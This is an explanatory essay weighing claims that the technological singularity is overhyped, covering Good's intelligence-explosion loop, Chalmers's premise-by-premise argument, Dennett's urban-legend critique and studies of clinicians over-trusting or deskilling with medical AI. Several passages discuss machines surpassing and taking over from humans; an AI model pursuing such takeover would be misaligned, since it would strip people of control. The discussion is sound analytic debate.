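# The case that the technological singularity is overhyped: Daniel Dennett, other critics and the replies

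## What the singularity claim says

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history caused by runaway technological growth, above all in machine intelligence. In the best-known version, people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. That machine designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and before long the most capable minds on Earth are machines. This process is called an intelligence explosion, and its expected result is superintelligence, intelligence far beyond that of the most capable humans. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared the prediction to an urban legend, and many computer scientists and economists share his doubts. Others, including some who run the leading AI companies, think the singularity has already begun.

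### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" first appeared in this sense in an obituary, Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, about accelerating technology that seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence and did not mention intelligent machines.

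The idea of an "ultraintelligent machine" came from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined it as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good held that human survival depended on building one early, and guessed that the first would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

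Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to the process Good had described. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from AI, but also from large computer networks that "wake up", from people merging closely with their computers, or from biologists improving the human brain. He believed von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, because its arrival would be "a point where our models must be discarded".

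Most people who know the term got it, directly or indirectly, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes the Singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, and he based his forecast on extending long-running trends in technology.

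### Three claims under one name

These writers made different predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an advocate of the intelligence explosion, separated three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, holds that each advance in technology speeds up the next, so the next fifty years will bring more change than the last fifty did. Vinge's school, the event horizon, holds that nobody can foresee what happens once smarter minds are running the world, just as you can't predict a champion chess computer's moves unless you play at its level. Good's school, the intelligence explosion, holds that intelligence improves intelligence in a feedback loop.

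Yudkowsky complained that people mash these ideas together. He thought they support one another in mild form but conflict in strong form. If technology follows smooth curves that let a forecaster date inventions decades ahead, the future is predictable. If self-improving machines take over research, progress will outpace the old curve. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like therefore contradicts both Vinge and Good.

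Eden (2016) was more forgiving in *The Singularity Controversy*, finding that all careful accounts share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. But he also found an ambiguity that Yudkowsky's sorting does not remove. Some writers mean superintelligent machines and others mean enhanced humans, and the machines are often presented as a threat but the enhanced humans as a triumph.

The term "singularity" has recently been used more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk posted much the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already placed humanity in the foothills of the singularity. Shivam compared these remarks in *AI singularity explained* and concluded that the speakers were using the same vocabulary to describe different positions. Altman had been more careful in his June 2025 essay,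 which described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, the process in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and uses each gain to make the next. He distinguished the larval version from a system that rewrites its own code with complete autonomy.

The business leaders in *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) mean a turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up, which is closer to Kurzweil's claim than to Good's. Clark (2026), a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 477* that the world is in the "early stages" because AI now works at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. Good's claim also has new backers. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports a warning from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic that automating AI research could trigger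 an intelligence explosion. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the executives never defined their term. His objection seems fair, because a person can agree that AI is speeding up change and still doubt that an explosion is coming, which is the claim most critics dispute.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

It is also the claim with the most explicit argument behind it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's reasoning so that an opponent could see exactly what there was to deny. Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, used three labels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is superintelligence, and his yardstick for it is a mouse: AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.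 The argument then runs:

1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion also has a timescale of roughly centuries. This is far more cautious than Kurzweil's forecast. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance by 2100. Showing that some popular date is wrong therefore doesn't refute his argument.

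The economist Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would bring about the same result anyway. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries, noted that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in three centuries. That gain might amount to AI+, but it is far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human.

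A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a loss of interest and a ban. The definition covers only obstacles to using the ability, because counting anything that prevents a singularity would make the conclusion close to trivial. A treaty that permanently halted AI research would therefore leave the argument intact, since the ability would still exist, but a discovery that machines cannot get much better at designing machines would refute it. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines would choose not to continue.

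He gave two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and the emulation would behave intelligently. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do so faster. Intelligence here refers only to behavior. Doubts about whether a machine could be conscious or really understand anything don't affect the argument, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way.

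Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because past a certain point, improving the emulation only makes it a more faithful copy of the brain. Machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

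Premise 3 is Good's loop, written as a mathematical induction. It assumes that the first AI+ is more intelligent than its maker by some ratio, and that every machine in the series can build a successor that exceeds it by at least the same ratio. The gains then multiply. If each generation gains 10 percent, the series reaches a hundred times human intelligence, Chalmers's illustrative figure for superintelligence, in 49 generations. The argument depends on the assumption that the gains do not shrink. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligence brings at least proportionally more ability to design intelligent systems.

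### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Forty-nine generations could take a week or a millennium. To justify "soon after", Chalmers adds that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. How much faster matters a great deal, which is why the type of growth is relevant.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, so its doubling time stays constant. Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with lily pads that double in number every few days. For months they cover less than 1 percent of a lake and the owner sees nothing to worry about, but then seven more doublings cover all of it. The function 2^t grows this way, becoming enormous but remaining finite at every date.

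Unlike exponential growth, hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking. The function 1/(1−t), for example, equals 1 at t = 0, 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4 and 8 at t = 7/8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit in before t = 1. The function has no value at t = 1, and mathematicians call that point a singularity.

Self-improvement could in principle produce such a curve. Chalmers quotes an early version of the argument from an article that Yudkowsky later abandoned. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, which fits infinitely many doublings into four years. Chalmers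 calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. He also accepts that physical limits would stop both short of infinity.

Walsh (2016), an AI researcher, points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that the word "singularity" fits only hyperbolic growth, whereas many proponents argue only for exponential growth. Kurzweil had already conceded that growth rates in his forecast stay finite, and that the rupture is how things would look to humans without enhancements. Eden traces the metaphor to black holes. So the objection to the word is minor, and Walsh himself calls it a quibble.

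The type of growth matters more for how much a proponent has to show. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, the same rise would take 20 years. Thorstad considers exponential growth often too slow for an explosion, and notes that most authors, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, assume faster growth.

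Twenty years is fast enough for Chalmers's claim, which allows decades. A doubling every two years would meet his timescale, but growth of 2 percent a year would not. The claim that superintelligence will arrive within months of AI+ requires a far shorter doubling time or hyperbolic growth.

Every version also requires the fast growth to last. Thorstad's cautionary example is world population, which grew exponentially or even hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century. A well-known model from 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026. In the 2019 projection that Thorstad cites, the United Nations expected the population to level off, with about 11 billion people by 2100.

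### What "overhyped" could mean

A critic who calls the singularity overhyped may be making any of three charges. One, made by Walsh, is that the singularity is improbable. He expected AI to pass human level within 30 or 40 years but saw no good reason to expect runaway improvement afterward.

Another charge is that the evidence is weak. Thorstad argues that sustained growth on this scale is an extraordinary claim, by which he means one with a low prior probability, and that it deserves little credence until someone produces correspondingly strong evidence. He does not say that it is physically impossible. (He does go further than the charge requires, and thinks the hypothesis is false.)

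The remaining charge is that attention to the singularity is misplaced. Two of Chalmers's commentators made it. Dennett thought dependence on the internet was a more important topic, and the computer scientist Drew McDermott ranked environmental catastrophe and nuclear war higher. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if others are more important. He wrote that if there is even a 1 percent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. This answers anyone who wants the subject dropped, but it is a weaker reply to the complaint that the subject gets too much attention, because a hundred is very few people.

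A person can accept one of these charges and reject another. They could find the evidence weak and still want governments to prepare, or find the event likely and still think that present harms should come first.

Chalmers had hoped that numbering his premises would make skeptics say which one they rejected. By his count, seven of the 26 commentaries were wholeheartedly skeptical, and four of those seven did not really engage with the argument. Still, the main objections have specific targets, and some of these objections deny none of the premises.

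| Objection | Target |
|---|---|
| A bare possibility is no basis for a forecast (Dennett's urban legend) | The evidence for the premises taken together |
| People will trust machines beyond the machines' competence, and that danger is nearer | No premise; the charge is misplaced attention |
| Intelligence is not one quantity that can keep rising | The scale that AI, AI+ and AI++ are supposed to be points on, and so every premise |
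| Past trends do not fix future dates | "Before long" and "soon after", and Kurzweil's dates far more than Chalmers's centuries |
| Each improvement is harder to find than the last | Premise 3, through the proportionality thesis |
| Computing power, experiments and materials cannot speed up along with the thinking | "Soon after" in premise 3; a severe enough shortage is a defeater |
| People still steer AI research, so the loop has not closed | Premises 2 and 3, as a description of present AI |
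| Even very capable machines would change the economy slowly | No premise; the step from superintelligence to a sudden break in history |

Few of these objections bear on premise 1 alone. Older critics did challenge it, including the philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus, who argued on different grounds that computers could not match human thought. Walsh and Thorstad are willing to grant that machines may reach roughly human intelligence. Granting this does little to weaken their case, because an explosion also requires each machine to be good enough at building the next.

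## Dennett's comparison with an urban legend

Dennett also granted that intelligent machines are possible. He held that physical brains produce human minds without anything extra, so he had no reason to think that only brains could produce minds. He objected to how people conclude that such machines are coming because they are possible.

In 2015 the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. Dennett replied with a short essay, *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015). An urban legend is a story that people pass on as true although nobody can trace it to any evidence. His example was the claim that anyone who sneezes, belches and farts at the same time will die.

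### How the belief could spread without evidence

Dennett thought the singularity resembled an urban legend in two ways. It is scientifically plausible enough that listeners concede it is possible in principle, and it has a punch line, "We'd be ruled by robots!", which gives them an enjoyable shudder and a reason to repeat it. The belief also persists because famous people have accepted it, among them Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Chalmers, and because it seems wise to start preparing now, whether the event is ten years away or a thousand.

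Dennett wrote this in the voice of someone who is being talked into the idea. Set out as steps, the reasoning is:

1. Nobody can show that the singularity is impossible.
2. It would be terrifying.
3. Brilliant people believe in it.
4. With so much at stake the date hardly matters, so planning should begin now.

No step in this sequence shows how likely the event is. Step 1 puts the probability above zero, and step 2 explains why people repeat the story. Step 3 is evidence only if the brilliant people had evidence of their own, and step 4 makes the missing probability seem unnecessary. Dennett called the singularity a meme, an idea that people copy from one another. Memes can spread because they are catchy, whether or not they are true. His essay therefore explains why many people might believe in a singularity even if none were coming, which is different from arguing that none is coming.

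Step 4 is the most defensible of the four, since people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. But insurers know roughly how often houses burn down. Without a similar estimate, people should, by the same reasoning, plan for every frightening story that nobody can refute. Chalmers avoided this problem by naming a probability, the 1 percent chance within a century that he thought would justify a hundred people's work.

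Even with an estimate of the singularity's probability, planning for it is worthwhile only if the planning can achieve something. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubted that it could in *The Singularity Is Far*. He had not chosen to spend his life worrying about the singularity, mainly because he thought much easier questions had to come first. He gave the same reason for not working on P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field. Chalmers answered this kind of doubt by arguing that thinking about the singularity now might not improve the outcome, but that nobody can judge whether it would without first doing much of that thinking.

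Dennett also made the legend's punch line part of his definition of the singularity, as the moment when AI surpasses its creators in intelligence "and takes over the world". Chalmers defined it in 2010 as an explosion to ever greater levels of intelligence, and discussed separately how to keep the result safe. A machine could be far more intelligent than any human and still do what people ask, while a fairly limited machine could do enormous damage if an army put it in charge of weapons. Dennett's event requires both superior intelligence and a takeover, so it cannot be more probable than superior intelligence alone, and doubts about a takeover are not by themselves objections to an intelligence explosion.

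Good himself came to expect the takeover, so it was not Dennett's invention. In *The human era is ending*, Gray (2023) quotes a 1998 autobiographical note in which Good returned to his old statement that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine. He now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction".

### What Chalmers had that a legend lacks

Chalmers's account of how he came by the idea fits Dennett's picture well. Chalmers recalled that as a graduate student in the early 1990s he felt he had thought up the intelligence explosion himself, though he had probably absorbed it from others, as people do with memes. He had certainly come across *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec that discusses it. But unlike people who repeat urban legends, Chalmers then wrote out his premises, argued for each one and let critics attack them in a journal.

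Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, praised Chalmers's paper for its clarity and fairness, and compared it to a mystery story that reveals its solution only at the end. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, the guest editor's overview of the journal issue, reports that Dennett set the singularity aside and discussed consciousness, especially Chalmers's view that consciousness is a further fact beyond the physical ones. Goebel (2024), in *Dualism (5)*, reproduces the passage in which Dennett briefly dismisses the singularity, calling thinking about it "a singularly imprudent pastime" because it draws attention away from people's dependence on the internet.

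Chalmers classed three of the 26 commentaries, including Dennett's, as mildly skeptical because they played down the singularity without quite saying that it would not happen. He found only one concrete objection in Dennett's paper, that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too centered on humans. He concluded that Dennett gave no reason to deny any of the premises.

That verdict is accurate, and it fits the 2015 essay too. A critic can doubt an unsupported premise without refuting it, but Chalmers had offered support for his, including arguments from brain emulation and from evolution. A critic who has read these arguments and remains unconvinced should be able to explain where they fall short, but Dennett did not say.

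The comparison with an urban legend is more convincing as a description of the wider public. Most people who have heard of the singularity have never read Chalmers or Good. They heard about it from a film, a podcast or a famous entrepreneur, and many would struggle to give a reason for expecting it. Their belief may well have spread in the way Dennett described, but whether it is true depends on arguments they haven't seen.

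### The rapture of the geeks

Some critics think people believe in the singularity because of what they hope for. In *Singularity Schtick*, a Scientific American blog post about Kurzweil, the science writer John Horgan referred to the "Singularity" cult and repeated a joke that calls the event the "rapture of the geeks". The rapture is the moment when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven.

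The philosopher John Gray developed the comparison in The New York Review of Books in 2011. Kurzweil had set 2045 as the date of a profound transformation. He expected people to survive the death of their bodies as software, and intelligence to spread throughout the universe. Gray found older versions of these ideas. Apocalyptic myths also promise that a single event will interrupt history and transform the world. The Gnostics, and some Christians and Platonists, pictured a spark of consciousness held in a mortal body. The Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin believed that matter was becoming steadily more conscious and would eventually form a single self-aware universe. Kurzweil himself used religious language, writing that evolution moves "inexorably toward this conception of God". In HuffPost's *Are Sergey Brin And Mark Zuckerberg God-Builders?*, Gray added that similar hopes of defeating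 death through technology were common in Russia about a century ago.

Gray said that these resemblances did not refute Kurzweil. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. In 1931 the physicist Georges Lemaître, who was also a Catholic priest, proposed an early form of the big bang theory, in which the universe began as a single "primeval atom". Some of his colleagues distrusted the idea because it sounded too much like Genesis.

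Origins do matter when someone's belief is offered as evidence for a claim. The belief is evidence only if that person would have been less likely to hold it had the claim been false. A weather forecaster's expectation of rain passes this test. But if people believe in the singularity because they dread death or enjoy a frightening story, they would believe in it just as readily if no singularity were coming, and neither their number nor their fame would be evidence for it. For this reason, Dennett was right to distrust a list of famous converts. An argument is different, because readers can check its premises without trusting the person who wrote it. Doubters may also have motives, since it is comforting to think that nothing will surpass human minds.

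A psychological explanation also has to fit the belief in question. The hope of living forever might account for Kurzweil's forecast, but it can't account for the fear that machines will kill everyone. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker attributed that fear to people projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto machines when they assume that anything intelligent will want to dominate. His explanation also identifies a doubtful step in the reasoning, from being intelligent to wanting power. This objection applies to the takeover in Dennett's definition but not to the intelligence explosion in Chalmers's.

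Gray also raised a substantive objection to Kurzweil, who describes evolution as moving toward greater order and calls this progress. Natural selection has no goal, so Kurzweil can't appeal to Darwin for the idea that the universe is heading anywhere. Chalmers doesn't rely on that idea, because he uses evolution only to show that a process without foresight can produce intelligence.

By 2023 Gray was alarmed about AI himself. In a review of a new edition of James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, he still found the echoes of religion "unmistakable" but judged that Barrat had based his case for the danger on evidence. He kept one part of his earlier criticism, that the expectation of a single godlike intelligence was left over from monotheism. He thought conflict among a number of AI systems was at least as plausible.

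### A bridge across the Atlantic

The 2015 essay says little about why something possible might never happen. Dennett gave his reasons in March 2019, in a debate with Chalmers before more than 1,200 people in Brooklyn. Brockman (2019) published the transcript as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* Chalmers presented Good's loop, predicted that superintelligence would not arrive within twenty or even fifty years, and said people had to think about it anyway. Dennett replied that he agreed with almost all of this but would have put the emphasis elsewhere.

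Dennett added that many things are obviously possible but will never be actual. People could build a bridge across the Atlantic, but they won't do it in a hundred years or in a thousand, because it would cost too much and be foolish. He thought the same was true of many imagined AI projects, and that some of them would cause more problems than they solved.

Dennett said "we're not going to see" conscious AI, which is a different prediction from one about superintelligence. One reason he gave was that the world already has plenty of conscious agents, and that artificial ones would be "not so wonderful" by comparison. He wanted smart tools, not artificial colleagues that could bear moral responsibility for decisions. He also disliked the prospect of autonomous agents that their makers could back up and restore, because that kind of invulnerability would make their relations with people very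 different from people's relations with one another.

These are reasons not to want an artificial person, but they aren't reasons to turn down a machine that finds new drugs or designs better chips. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell sent in a question about machines that pursue goals with great competence but are not conscious, Dennett answered that there can be very intelligent systems that are not conscious in any interesting way. His reasons for expecting no conscious AI therefore don't apply to superintelligence, and anyone who wants to extend the bridge comparison to it needs other reasons.

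The comparison is also less of a challenge to Chalmers than it seems. If people could build such machines but chose not to, their choice would be what Chalmers calls a motivational defeater. His conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", so Dennett could accept the whole argument and still expect no singularity. Their remaining disagreement is about whether people who could build such machines would hold back.

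Chalmers doubted that AI would remain a tool that only advises people. He pointed out that navigation software only showed drivers a route until Tesla added a button that let the car follow the route itself, within limits. He expected armies to move in the same way from software that advises soldiers about targets to weapons that fire on their own, because human decisions would be too slow in a serious war. When he spoke at the military academy at West Point, he asked whether the military would want to prevent a superintelligence, and was told that an American one would be better than a Chinese one. Good had similarly written in his 1998 note that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Gray also saw no chance of a pause in AI development, given the rivalry between companies and between states. Such rivalry is a strong reason to doubt a voluntary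 pause, but a weaker reason to doubt that governments could ever agree on limits and enforce them.

The bridge is also a poor comparison because AI can earn money at every stage of its development. Half a bridge across the Atlantic is worthless, so its builders would have to pay nearly the whole cost before they earned anything, and ships and aircraft already cross the ocean. An AI company can sell a somewhat better system this year and spend the income on the next one. Nobody has to decide that superintelligence is worth its full price, as long as somebody always wants the next improvement. By 2026 leading AI companies were using their systems to help develop the successors, and Clark, the Anthropic cofounder, was describing AI that sometimes worked autonomously at the frontier of science. Dennett's hope that people would confine themselves to tools looks much weaker than it did in 2019.

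Strong incentives to build autonomous AI don't guarantee that people will succeed, just as alchemists had every incentive to make gold and still failed. When Chalmers pressed him on incentives, Dennett turned to the difficulty of the task and said that the people who thought autonomous AI was coming soon were "just wrong". His example was Watson, IBM's question-answering system. He estimated that it was less than one percent of an intelligent conscious AI, and thought that turning it into an autonomous agent would take many person-centuries of work that nobody yet knew how to do. Chalmers replied that Watson was mainly an exercise in knowledge engineering, in which people supply a large database and ways of using it, and that the excitement was now about machine learning. Since progress has come mostly from machine learning, an estimate based on Watson was a poor guide to how hard the remaining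 work would be.

Dennett also said that evening that he was not "deathly afraid right now", but four years later he and Chalmers both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported on the one-sentence statement, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not mention superintelligence or self-improvement, so Dennett could sign it without expecting a singularity. He may have been thinking of the danger he had raised instead, that people would trust machines beyond the machines' competence. Still, his signature is in some tension with his earlier view that alarm about AI taking over was mainly a distraction.

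### Who has to prove what

Pinker had made the point about possibility more bluntly in 2008, in a special report on the singularity by the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity" and wrote that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible. As a child he had heard about domed cities, underwater cities, mile-high buildings, commuting by jet pack and nuclear-powered cars, and none of them had arrived. *Singular Simplicity*, an article by the philosopher Nordmann (2008) in the same report, suggests why such pictures are persuasive. The story of the singularity takes exponential growth to its logical conclusion, and the result is so bold that its "incredibility pushes aside incredulity".

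Pinker's list shows that vivid forecasts can fail, but not how often they do, because he picked only failures. Someone else could list forecasts that came true, such as powered flight, the Moon landing and video calls. Several of his examples also failed because hardly anyone wanted them enough to pay for them, as with the Atlantic bridge. Pinker's phrase "not the slightest reason" was too strong even in 2008, because Good had given a reason in 1965, though a critic may think it a bad one.

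Thorstad makes the more careful version of this objection when he demands extraordinary evidence for the growth that an intelligence explosion requires. He argues that it is not enough to show that such growth is physically possible, to show that present evidence fails to rule it out, or to offer a few suggestive considerations. Proponents need to give "many excellent reasons", he argues, partly because of how much growth some of them assume. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in under 18 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

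The rule behind the demand is Bayes's theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In its simplest form,

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence,

where the strength is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that a claim starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Evidence with a strength of 100, which would be impressive in most settings, raises it to only about 9 percent. To reach about 91 percent, the strength has to be 10,000. A person who starts at 1 in 10 needs far less, because the same evidence with a strength of 100 takes them to about 92 percent.

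Much therefore depends on the starting point, which Thorstad's reasoning does not put a number on. He can point to the many quantities that grew fast for a while and then leveled off, as world population is expected to do, while proponents can point to computer hardware. A capacity that doubles every two years for fifty years grows about 33 millionfold, so long exponential growth has a precedent in this field, though Thorstad doubts that intelligence grew along with the hardware. The demand is hardest to meet for forecasts like the one in Bostrom's model. Chalmers allows centuries for the first human-level machine and decades for each later stage, so his claim is less extraordinary and needs less support.

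His argument still needs a good deal of evidence, because its conclusion depends on three premises in a row. If a reader gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has a probability of about 51 percent. At 50 percent for each premise, the probability is 12.5 percent. Both figures must still be lowered to allow for defeaters. A probability of 12.5 percent is far too low to justify announcing that the singularity is coming, but it is far above the level at which people usually ignore a danger of this size. The evidence can therefore be strong enough to justify preparation even if it is too weak for a forecast.

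Dennett's argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who presents the singularity as a forecast. They have to do more than show that it is possible, that it would be horrifying and that famous people believe in it. Chalmers accepted that burden when he argued for his premises. But a critic who declares that the singularity will never happen is also making a forecast and needs to give reasons. Thorstad accepts this and gives separate grounds for doubting that intelligence could keep growing so fast, including evidence that good ideas become harder to find as research proceeds.

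## Dennett's rival danger: machines trusted beyond their competence

Dennett thought that alarm about superintelligence distracted people from a nearer disaster, in which they would hand control of their affairs to machines that cannot think. This would require no further breakthroughs in AI. His forecast must meet the same burden of proof that he placed on the singularity, but it is easier to test because people have already handed over a good deal of control.

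### How sensible steps could end badly

Dennett began his 2015 account with tasks that hardly anyone regrets handing to machines. Only a fool would do large sums on paper when a calculator is faster and almost never wrong. GPS tracks a driver's position better than the driver can. If a machine diagnoses illness more reliably than any doctor, he argued, doctors will be morally obliged to use it, and one who defies it will be inviting a malpractice suit. He thought law and even science done by hand could become niche crafts, like hand-knitted sweaters.

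Dennett saw nothing wrong with any single step in handing skills over to machines, but along the way people credit the machine with more understanding than it has. So they ask it to do things its makers never designed it for, and they believe the answers. They also stop practicing the skill they have handed over, until they are helpless without the machine. The process ends with machines that are "basically clueless in almost all regards" holding authority far beyond their competence.

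Dennett had seen how readily people credit machines with minds. In Brockman's transcript of the 2019 debate, he recalled working on Cog, a robot at MIT. When one of his teaching assistants shook the robot's hand, its springy movement made the assistant scream "It's alive!", although the arm was clamped to a bench and not attached to the robot.

Misplaced trust does harm only when the machine is wrong, but lost skill can do harm even if the machine is never wrong, because it may stop working. In 2019 Dennett asked his audience whether anyone still knew how to extract a square root by hand. Few people mind having lost that skill, because calculators are cheap and everywhere. Dennett worried far more about the internet, and thought that if it crashed, the panic could destroy society in a few days.

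Progress in AI also affects the two problems differently. The word "clueless" is hard to apply to systems that by 2026 were proving new theorems. As machines improve at a task, people who trust them with it make fewer mistakes, but they also have less reason to keep practicing it themselves. Dennett's conclusion about authority therefore holds only if people give machines authority faster than the machines gain competence.

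### Trusting a machine that is wrong

Medicine offers good tests of misplaced trust because researchers can compare a doctor's verdict with the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 20 percent of mammograms correctly, down from 80 percent. Very experienced ones fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. The researchers planted far more errors than a working system would make, so the experiment shows that bad advice can mislead experts but not how often it does so in a clinic.

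Dennett blamed such mistakes on the habit of seeing a mind in the machine. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributing it either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy about equally. This suggests a simpler cause, that doctors lean on advice when they are unsure, whoever gives it. If so, reminding them that a machine has no real understanding may not protect them much. In a further trial, wrong advice from a chatbot misled physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped a little.

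The sepsis program that Sánchez describes comes closest to having authority beyond its competence, and it could gain that authority without anyone imagining that it had a mind. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated the program independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors could not easily notice these failures because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

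Elsewhere, relying on machines has improved results. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and their workload fell by 44 percent. Doctors may also trust a machine too little. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent on difficult written cases, those who could not scored 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The researchers did not measure why the physicians gained so little, but one explanation they offered was that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

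Dennett wrote that people always tend to credit machines with too much understanding. These results suggest instead that people judge machines' competence poorly and can trust them either too much or too little. That is a serious problem, but it does not lead people to hand machines steadily more authority.

### Use it or lose it

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarizes a study that Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced software that helps doctors spot growths, and then used it in only some examinations. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without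 it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the software caused the fall. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and Zhou points out that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect what they found. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits.

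A newer study found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 percent before they had the software, 26.7 percent while they used it and 27.2 percent afterward. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with the software and was 36.3 percent afterward. Neither group was significantly worse at the end than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using the software in their other examinations, so any loss of skill might disappear once doctors stop using it. *Endoscopy*'s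 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year study at a single center that also found no decline, though the research team included developers of the software.

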